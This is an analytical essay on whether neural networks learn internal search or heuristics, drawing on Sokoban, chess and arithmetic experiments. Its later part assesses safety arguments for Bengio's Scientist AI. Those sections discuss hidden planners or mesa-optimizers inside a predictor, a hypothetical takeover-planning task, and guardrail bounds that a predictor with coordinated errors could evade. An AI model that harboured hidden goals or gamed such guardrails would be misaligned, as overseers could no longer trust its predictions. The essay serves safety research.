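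*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives the clearest measurements of the effect of width. The networks trained on a mixture in which a set of rare tasks made up 10% of the data. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks switched from retrieving stored tasks to a different mode of inference, much as in the regression experiments. They switched at 32 rare tasks when the width was 32 and at about 390 when it was 512. With 256 rare tasks, therefore, the widest networks still retrieved stored tasks, while the narrow ones no longer did. However, the sixteenfold increase in width multiplied the number of weights in the layers by about 256 and raised the threshold only twelvefold, with little gain from the last increase in width.

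In that experiment, more rare tasks also meant less data for each. When the researchers held the data per task constant, the networks kept retrieving stored tasks at every number tested, up to 256. They conclude that the shrinking data per task causes the change and that capacity only shifts where it occurs. This agrees with the results of Raventós and colleagues below their threshold but not above it, where more sequences per task moved the network toward ridge regression. The newer experiment used at most 256 rare tasks, so it may not have passed that threshold.

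*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) looks for the cause in the data, analyzing documents generated from D hidden topics over a vocabulary of K words. Above a threshold number of topics, the general solution appears first and is later replaced by a specialized one, which needs a total amount of text proportional to D × K. Trained transformers followed this rule without any fitted constants, and the rule does not include network size.

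According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the effect of task diversity does not require a transformer or a model that learns new internal features. A model easily picks up the average and spread of the training tasks, which are all that ridge regression needs. Storing the list of tasks requires finer statistics, which fade as the number of tasks grows because the list increasingly resembles the bell curve it was drawn from. Adding tasks therefore makes storage less useful as well as harder, so a switch to the general method does not by itself measure compression pressure.

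The extreme case is a model too simple to store a list of tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarizes a theory by Lu and colleagues for a simplified kind of attention, in which the threshold for learning a general method is reached when there are as many training tasks as input dimensions. For the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues, that would be eight tasks, but their transformer kept specializing in its training tasks up to at least 16,384 of them. Much of the gap is presumably because a full transformer can store much more.

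### General methods that are not search

None of the general methods in these experiments is search, because none generates candidate answers and chooses among them. Ridge regression evaluates a formula, and the other methods copy a label or count transitions.

If anything, the stored-task predictor is closer to search. It holds M candidates, scores each against the examples and, as the examples accumulate, settles on the best. Where a short formula was available, the preference for the more compact solution led away from comparing candidates. (A trained network need not compare them one by one. In Gibson's memorizing networks, one vector represents the probabilities of all the chains at once.)

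The general method can be more complex than ridge. When Raventós and colleagues drew the hidden numbers from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, ridge was no longer the best predictor for new tasks. The threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and above it the network approached the performance of one trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. This is still a problem of estimating a few numbers from noisy examples, however.

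The experiments also leave out the alternative that matters most for route-finding, an intermediate solution like the compass rule. Their networks could learn only a complete list or a method that works everywhere.

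## Whether pressure to compress selects search in networks of fixed depth

Even if training favors compact solutions, this leads to search only if search is still compact when encoded in a network's weights. Dijkstra's algorithm is a short program because it repeats the same steps in a loop. A feed-forward network has no loop, so information passes through each layer only once, and each layer has its own weights.

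### What a loop takes up in weights

If one step of a search takes c weights, T steps take Tc weights in a feed-forward network but only c in a recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at each step. Heuristics don't need repeated steps, so H heuristics of r weights each take Hr weights in either kind of network. Search is therefore more compact than heuristics if Hr is greater than c in a recurrent network, but only if Hr is greater than Tc in a feed-forward network.

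The table uses invented values of 100,000 weights for a step of search and 1,000 for a rule.

| Steps of search | Weights in a recurrent network | Weights in a feed-forward network | Rules that fit in the same recurrent space | Rules that fit in the same feed-forward space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 2 million | 100 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | 10,000 |

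If 3,000 rules were as accurate as a 100-step search, pressure to compress would favor whichever was more compact, which would be the search in the recurrent network and the rules in the feed-forward one.

*Searching for Search*, a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that a transformer also has to learn each copy of a routine separately. If a search evaluates positions at several stages, the network needs an evaluation routine at each stage, and improving the routine in one layer doesn't improve the copy in another.

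### Searches with fewer steps

The number of steps depends on the algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm can take up to 4,580 steps on the map of Manhattan, one for each intersection. If street lengths don't matter, a network could instead start at the origin and, at each step, mark every intersection one street beyond those already marked. A route of 100 streets then takes 100 steps.

A third method stores the set of places one can reach from each intersection. If A's set contains B, the network adds B's set to A's. Each step can double the range of the sets, so seven steps cover routes of up to 128 streets. In a feed-forward network with 100,000 weights per step, the first method would take 458 million weights, the second 10 million and the third 700,000.

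The method with the fewest steps needs the most working memory. Storing one bit for each pair of intersections takes 2.6 megabytes, while marking intersections from a single origin takes 4,580 bits. The network that Vendrov imagined had 100 kilobytes. A shallow network can avoid many of the steps of a loop, but only if it has enough memory to work on many intersections at once. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that a logarithmic number of layers is both necessary and sufficient for transformers to learn which points in a graph are connected.

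### Search on a fixed budget of computation

Vendrov objected that search uses up some of the fixed amount of computation a network can do per answer, which is 5 billion multiplications and additions in his hypothetical network. If a route passes 20 junctions with a choice of three roads at each, there are about 3.5 billion possible routes. Checking them all at 1,000 operations each would take about 700 times as many operations as the network can do per answer.

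Wentworth replied that efficient searches do not go through complete candidates like this. Given a point halfway along the route, the network can solve two problems of ten junctions each, with about 118,000 half-routes to check in total. If each check takes the same amount of computation as before, this uses 2% of the budget. Given three points along the route, the network has only 972 quarter-routes to check.

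A search needs heuristics to choose the intermediate points, which is the hard part. Wentworth's example is a person with a full calendar who plans a trip to the grocery store. Free time is the tightest constraint, so the person looks for an open slot first and picks a store later. The same rule helps with planning a meeting or a vacation. Wentworth argues that such rules depend on the environment but not much on the goal, so a network could learn them once and use them for many goals. It could also store the solutions to recurring subproblems.

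This answers the objection about computation well, but a planner of this kind consists largely of stored rules and only occasionally compares alternatives. Oliver Sourbut commented that Wentworth's definition of search seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which doesn't involve comparing alternatives. If so, the networks that learned ridge regression would also count as searching.

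Vendrov's own description also limits his objection. Because the architecture fixes the amount of computation, a rule that gives its answer after five layers saves none, since the remaining layers run anyway. Using those layers for search gives up only what they could otherwise have added to the answer, which is little where further heuristics barely help. This agrees with the exception he made for mazes generated afresh each time.

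### Running the same weights again

Each layer of an ordinary transformer reuses its weights across all positions in the text at once, so no position can use what that layer has just computed for another. A looped transformer also reuses its weights in sequence, running the same block of layers several times before it answers. The description length of T steps therefore falls from Tc to c, as in a recurrent network.

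Language models also loop when they write out their reasoning, because each token they write becomes part of the input and the whole network runs again. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence while storing weights for only 50 layers.

In this loop, higher layers can read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but only the written token goes back to the first layer. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, so a long search has to write down much of its progress in the text, such as which places it has visited and which it still has to try. Mathematicians have proved that a transformer that writes out steps can in principle simulate any computer program, but the proof does not show that training will find the right weights.

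### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without building in any planning procedure. Their main network runs a stack of three modules three times before each move. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network. On harder levels, extra computation before the first move raised its success rate by about 5%.

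They also compared three ways of arranging nine steps of computation. One module run nine times did worse than three modules run three times. Nine modules with separate weights, run once each, learned more slowly at first but ended at 94% on levels of medium difficulty, compared with 91.5% for the three-by-three network. The nine-module network kept its memory from one move to the next, so it was not purely feed-forward.

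These results concern behavior, which a large set of heuristics might also produce. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of a network of the three-by-three type. The classifiers predicted, for each square, from which side the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a plan. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several parts growing at once, and they improved when the network had more time.

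To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's internal activity so that it marked the short route as unused and the long route's first step as planned. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of similar size. When the agent had to push a box along the route, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

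In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in a network with 1.29 million parameters. The researchers could predict pushes 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. On hard levels, editing the plan changed the next push as intended in 49% of cases, or in 82.5% if they counted success with any of the three alternative directions. The agent often walked in a circle at the start of a level, which gave the network time to extend its plan. When the researchers made it wait six steps first, about three quarters of these circles disappeared.

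Even so, they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They could not find a value that the network assigned to each competing plan, and the benefit of extra time did not track the number of positions A* examines on the same level.

A later paper from largely the same team, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced the mechanism through the weights and did find competition between plans. It showed that parts of the network's memory, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. One set of weights extends a path one square at a time. When a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last steps, so another path can take over. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Both paths stayed active when the researchers cut the connections responsible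 for this suppression.

Clearing the long-term contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Four other networks trained from different starting weights had the same kinds of mechanism.

The network searches in the sense used here because it builds partial routes and selects among them when given a new level. Its selection criterion, path strength, is unusual because it does not measure path length, even though the training reward penalizes every move. The network still usually selects short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable if path strength counts as an objective.

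Much of the compression in this case came from the architecture. A filter that connects 32 channels to 32 channels over a 3 × 3 patch has 9,216 weights, and the network applies it to all 100 squares of the grid in each of three passes. Without weight sharing, the same computation would take about 2.8 million weights. The designers had built in the loop, so training only had to find a useful step to repeat.

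However, recurrence may not be necessary. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feed-forward network that plays Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network represents a plan that affects its moves.

### Look-ahead in chess without a loop

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in one pass with no recurrence. To avoid positions where simple heuristics are enough, the paper uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't.

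In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a third move that completes the plan. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

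One attention head carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in that head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move's landing square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This shows look-ahead along one line of play, but search also requires comparing alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence of such comparison in 609 puzzles chosen to study alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other. Cruz also detected traces of moves up to the seventh, although the seventh was close to the limit. The strength of the effects varied greatly with the type of position.

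Leela also gives an idea of how much a network repeats when it has no loop. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads, out of 360, that follow the legal moves of a single type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They are spread over all the layers. Each has about 98,000 weights, not counting an extra component that also shapes attention, so together they account for 7.7 million weights, or 7% of the network. A network that could reuse heads might need only one for each type of piece. The heads are unlikely to be exact copies, and they probably have simpler uses as well, but training evidently left a good deal of repetition in the network.

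Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would play if the computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. A comparable set contains 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. Jenner's tests gave similar results on the 8,648 unsolved puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. The late layers had shifted toward safer moves, while 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from this preference, it found the correct move in 71.7% of the unsolved puzzles.

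So one network can contain both search-like computation and heuristics, and the heuristics can override a correct result. Comparing Hr with Tc treats them as alternatives and leaves out this mixture. Chess may also favor look-ahead more than most tasks do. Leela's network learns to match the choices of a tree search, so its training targets already contain the results of looking ahead.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

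Language models provide the best-documented case of heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four of them answer short problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, the main model studied, every number up to 1,000 is a single token. About 500,000 addition problems have both numbers and the answer in this range, and a table of the answers takes about 5 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store that table about 3,000 times over. The school method of adding digit by digit and carrying is far shorter than the table.

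The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, rather than by running a general algorithm or recalling memorized answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. Each adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up the highest. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, are enough to get most answers right. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable rule. Such rules also accounted for most correct answers early in training, so they did not replace an earlier algorithm.

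Arithmetic doesn't require search, so this doesn't directly test whether compression favors search. But it does show that training a large model doesn't always produce the shortest general method, even when a very short one exists. The small transformer that learned modular addition on a clock found a compact method, but it had nothing else to learn, saw the same examples thousands of times and trained with strong weight decay. Llama3-8B had to learn arithmetic along with everything else in its text.

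### Graph search and added parameters

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on a task that does call for search. The network reads a graph, given as a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal, and names the next point on a path to the goal. They used new graphs throughout training, so memorizing answers did not help. A question's difficulty depends on its lookahead, the number of steps the network must search ahead to find the goal.

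In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually one or two. A six-layer transformer trained on such graphs did badly when the lookahead was larger. Another transformer with the same architecture and size was trained on graphs in which simple rules do not help and every lookahead up to 20 is equally common. It became nearly perfect on both these graphs and ordinary random ones, so the improvement came from the training data.

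Saparov and colleagues found that the successful networks use the method that merges sets of reachable points. A lookahead of 20 needs only five doublings, so a network with a fixed depth of six layers can do this search.

Larger graphs were much harder to learn. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size grew. Adding parameters did not help. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but a network's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to get past the plateau.

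Letting the network write out its steps only partly helped. Transformers with three layers could learn to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up, but learning this was still harder on larger graphs. Larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total. Storage does not seem to be the obstacle in any of these experiments, since extra weights would then have helped. Saparov and colleagues suggest that much larger models, looped transformers or training that starts with easier questions might do better.

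### Varying the number of parameters

A direct test of the objection from spare parameters would keep the task, depth and data the same, vary only the number of parameters, and look for search inside each network. Saparov and colleagues varied the number of parameters in this way, but they compared the resulting networks only by their loss. They analyzed the mechanism in the small six-layer networks. Low loss on questions that defeat simple rules suggests search, but it does not show whether the larger networks also relied on heuristics.

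Nikankin and colleagues looked inside Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, and found similar collections of rules in both. However, the task they studied does not need search.

In the Sokoban experiments, Guez and colleagues also trained networks of two sizes on only 10,000 levels. A typical solution has 30 moves at 2 bits each, so all the solutions take about 600,000 bits. The larger, three-by-three network has 1.29 million parameters and could store the solutions four times over at 2 bits per parameter, so it is overparameterized relative to this training set. It still solved new levels only 6.5 percentage points less often than training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the smaller network, which had a single module run once and about 300,000 fewer parameters.

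In this case the network with more spare parameters memorized less. But it also performed nine steps of computation per move, compared with one for the smaller network, and this may be why it memorized less. Taufeeque and colleagues later found in their 2024 study that their main results also hold for a single-module network, so the smaller design can also plan. But they trained it on 900,000 levels, whose solutions would take up about 54 million bits, more than either network could have stored.

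These cases suggest that search is most likely where questions keep changing, simple rules soon fail, and the network can either reuse its weights or carry out the search in a few parallel steps. Sokoban in a recurrent network meets all these conditions, and the specially built graphs meet them up to a certain size. Arithmetic does not meet them all, because small rules cover it well.

The number of spare parameters can change how much the difference between Hr and Tc matters, but not which is larger. When a network has no loop and Tc exceeds Hr, pressure to compress works against search, and spare parameters would make search easier to learn by giving the network room for the repeated steps.

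## What this means for networks trained to approximate Bayesian posteriors

Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to answer questions honestly and have no goals of its own. It relies on a large neural network trained to approximate Bayesian probabilities. Part of the case for its safety is that this network will never have spare capacity, so any hidden planning would make its predictions worse. Spare parameters would therefore weaken this argument as well as the argument for learned search.

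### Theories and an inference network

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, each made of statements linked by cause and effect. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right.

By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior (its probability before the data) times the probability it gives to the data. To give the correct probability, the inference machine should average the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 90% and puts the risk of an action at 1%, while another has a posterior of 10% and puts it at 80%. The correct answer is 8.9%, but a system that used only the most probable theory would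 answer 1%.

Exact averaging is usually impossible because there are too many theories and unstated facts to sum over. The proposal therefore uses amortized inference, which trains one network to answer many questions directly, so that most of the computation happens in training. The world model supplies the training examples by sampling theories and simulating cases from them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although strong play requires a large network. Go programs became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules.

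### Unlimited data and the function to be learned

Bengio and colleagues say that only computation, not data, limits how far the inference network can scale, because the world model can generate any number of examples. They expect a larger network to always do better. Real observations still limit how good the theories are. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system that never acts cannot tell causes from correlations. A commenter replied that the order of events and people's ordinary causal language supply some of the missing assumptions. If the objection is right, the network will learn to accurately infer what the wrong theories imply.

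When training examples are unlimited, the dataset has no fixed size, so a surplus of parameters relative to the dataset has no clear meaning. A surplus can still be defined relative to the function the network is learning, which here is the posterior probability for every question it might face.

Suppose the world consists of n yes-or-no facts, and a question asks for the probability of one of them. Each of the other facts can be given as true, given as false or left out, so there are n × 3ⁿ⁻¹ possible questions. With 10 facts there are about 197,000. At 8 bits per answer and 2 bits per parameter, a network could store every answer in about 790,000 parameters. With 30 facts there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ questions, and storing every answer would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ parameters.

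A theory of those 30 facts can be very short. If each fact depends on two others, it takes 10 bits per fact to name those two and 32 bits to give four probabilities, so the whole theory takes 1,260 bits. A short program could answer any question from this theory by adding up the probabilities of every way the unstated facts could turn out, but there may be over 500 million combinations. Like Dijkstra's algorithm, this method relies on a long loop, so a network of fixed depth would need a shortcut or heuristics.

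The Scientist AI is meant to answer questions about any statement in natural language, so no network could store a lookup table of all the answers. Bengio and colleagues also suggest versions for single fields of science. A large network trained on a narrow field is the most likely to have more parameters than its function requires.

### The prior over theories does not act on the weights

The proposal explicitly favors short theories. Each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior, so 10 extra bits divide it by 1,024. Better predictions can make up for this. A theory that is 10 bits longer but needs 0.01 fewer bits to encode each of 1,000 observations has the same posterior as the shorter one.

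This prior determines which answers are correct, but not how the network computes them. Training compares the network's probabilities with the correct ones, so a network that searches and one that applies heuristics get the same score if they give the same probabilities. Any preference between them must come from something that acts on the weights, such as limited capacity, weight decay or the biases of the architecture and optimizer. A network could therefore need billions of parameters to reason about even a short theory.

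Bengio and colleagues describe an "implicit form of regularization" of the inference network, but the effect they explain is on which theories are favored. The world model may use the inference network to estimate how well each theory fits the data. If a theory requires long calculations, the network is likely to underestimate its fit, which lowers the theory's posterior weight. For large molecules, this favors the approximations of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics. The favored theories are quicker to use, but they may be longer to state than the ones they replace.

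### The claim of constant pressure

The same paper uses both the prior and the limits on computation to argue against hidden agendas. A theory that included an agent's goals would need extra bits, which would lower its prior. The inference network is "under constant pressure" because its size, training time and computation per question are all too limited for exact inference, so any additional task, such as planning a takeover, would make its predictions less precise elsewhere.

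How much a hidden planner reduces accuracy depends on whether the network has spare capacity. Suppose accurate prediction can make use of U weights and the planner takes up h. In a network with at least U + h weights, the planner need not reduce accuracy. In a smaller network, the loss depends on how much the last weights improve accuracy. If error is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.1 (an invented figure), a planner that occupies 1% of the weights raises error by about 0.1%. Over billions of examples, even this small difference can affect what the network learns.

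Surplus parameters thus weaken the claim of constant pressure for the same reason they weaken the claim that compactness favors search, and a shortage strengthens both claims. One therefore cannot rely on a shortage to prevent hidden planning while also relying on a surplus to prevent search.

The other two limits can still constrain a network that has more parameters than it needs, but they don't always work against planning. If the early layers produce a good answer, the later layers still run and can do something else. Short training leaves less time to develop a planner, but also less time to remove one that has already formed. The modular-addition network, for example, took thousands of epochs to remove its memorized solution.

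The pressure also applies only to computation that doesn't improve predictions. If search helps the network find likely explanations, a shortage of parameters gives no reason to remove it. The network must also predict what people and other AI systems will plan and do. If it learns a general planning routine to do this, a hidden planner could reuse that routine and need few weights of its own. A shortage of parameters makes a separate planner harder to fit, but it may also encourage the network to learn a shared routine that a hidden planner could use.

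### Search without goals, and harm without search

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A diagnostic program that searches for the best explanation of a symptom chooses among explanations by how well they fit the evidence, which need not involve preferring any state of the world. Finding search inside the inference network would therefore not show that the network has goals.

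A goal-directed system may be harmless if it has few ways to affect the world. Bengio and colleagues call these ways affordances and list them with goal-directedness and intelligence as the three requirements for dangerous agency. An honest system with no goals may still contribute to harm. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that involves building an AI agent to do it. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the system check whether an answer is likely to cause harm before the answer is released.

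### The bound of 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a more formal argument, which defines danger by a system's effects. In this system, a guardrail uses the trained network, here called the predictor, to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. That increase is calculated from the correct posterior, not the predictor's own estimate.

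The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms depend on loss bands, which are groups of predictors with about the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random initial weights. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands, which is the chance of ending with a dangerous predictor. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, that chance is at most one in a billion.

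The theorem holds for a network of any size, but it is useful only if both terms are small enough, and neither can be computed directly in practice. A large C_bad can make the theorem useless even though it still holds. For example, if one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training makes all of them dangerous, C_bad is a trillion and the bound is 1.

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because of a requirement they call consequence invariance, which says that training must never reward a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Training that meets this requirement can favor dangerous predictors only by accident, through features such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss. Training the predictor on the results of its own actions would break the requirement.

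*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which criticizes a Bayesian harm bound by Bengio and others, asks whether one can check the conditions of such a guarantee without already knowing that the system is safe. The same question applies to C_bad. Bengio and colleagues propose a partial test, which is to check whether the features available to training predict which networks within a narrow loss band behave dangerously. If so, C_bad may be large. Bengio and colleagues also suggest searching each band for dangerous predictors, but acknowledge that such tests can refute the claim that R_shell is small but cannot prove it.

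### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give illustrative figures for a mental-health chatbot's guardrail, which would have to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, would make them all. The theorem does not assume independence.

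In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) made a similar argument using Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. He concluded that predictors that pursue goals fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. But accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random predictors, and training is meant to find them. Training also produces networks that win at Go. The initial rarity of goal-pursuing predictors is reassuring only if training doesn't tend to move toward them.

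The 2026 paper answers the worry about inner optimizers, its term for mesa-optimizers, in the same way. It argues that sustained harm requires a coordinated pattern of errors, whatever their cause, and that such patterns are rare within each loss band. It does not try to show that the predictor's weights contain no search. A malicious process hidden in the weights would have to appear in the system's explanations for its answers, or else make the predictor depart from the correct posterior on many safety questions.

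In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the network might acquire unstated preferences. They expect these preferences will be harder to hide if the system has to state its causal reasoning.

### Counting questions and counting parameters

An appendix to the 2026 paper estimates the dangerous share of a loss band after training. The share is at most

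exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and dΨ measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is under a neutral distribution of predictors. N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. K₀ accounts for the possibility that random weights produce such patterns more often than the neutral distribution does. K measures how well the features available to training can single out dangerous predictors, so it limits C_bad.

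In the simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. If 10,000 out of a million questions matter for the harm, they receive on average 1% of the total squared error. The table shows how dΨ depends on the share they must receive for the predictor to be dangerous. The authors expect K to be of the same order as the number of independent errors the harm requires, so the last column sets K to 10,000 and the other two terms to zero.

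| Share of squared error needed for harm | dΨ | Bound on the dangerous share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,960 | none (the formula gives more than 1) |
| 5% | 20,600 | 10⁻⁴'⁶⁰⁰ |
| 10% | 72,200 | 10⁻²⁷'⁰⁰⁰ |

The bound can be extremely strong or worthless, depending on how far the errors must concentrate on the questions that matter. Having more questions doesn't always strengthen it. If harm requires the questions that matter to have only twice the average share of errors, dΨ stays close to 0.19 times the number of those questions, however many others there are.

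The formula does not include the number of parameters, but that number affects whether errors can be independent. A network with a billion weights cannot set 10¹⁵ answers separately, because many answers depend on the same weights. One change inside the network could lower thousands of harm estimates at once. If such a flaw made one predictor in a million dangerous, R_shell would be at least about one in a million, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

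Random networks' preference for simple functions supports the same conclusion. If each bit of description halves a function's probability, a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to a description of about 66,000 bits. A rule such as "underestimate the risk whenever the user seems isolated" could produce 10,000 errors from a much shorter description. A 1,000-bit rule would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is still tiny but depends on the length of the rule, not the number of errors. A learned search with the wrong criterion could also produce many coordinated errors from a single cause.

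Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They note that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the harmful errors lay along flat, large-volume directions of the loss, the kind of geometry that the learning coefficient describes. They also suggest starting the network with all its probabilities near one half. A guardrail can miss a danger only by assigning it a low probability, so this would make dangerous errors less common at first.

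The loss may give little protection against a small set of harmful errors. Suppose safety questions receive 1% of the weight in training, spread evenly over a billion questions, and 10,000 wrong answers each add 5 nats. The average loss then rises by only 0.0000005 nats. A dangerous predictor could therefore have nearly the same loss as a safe one, so the argument has to rely on dangerous predictors being rare among those with similar loss.

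Adding parameters could strengthen this safety case in some ways and weaken it in others. More weights could make errors more independent, although Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the preference for simple functions to persist as networks grow. More weights also leave more room for a hidden planner. But they let the network get closer to the correct posterior, and a predictor that matched it on every question would give honest answers whatever algorithm it ran. The safety case includes this argument as a fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. The fallback still requires that the correct posterior be safe to deploy behind the guardrail, and that training come close enough to it on the questions that matter.

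LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built around the predictor.
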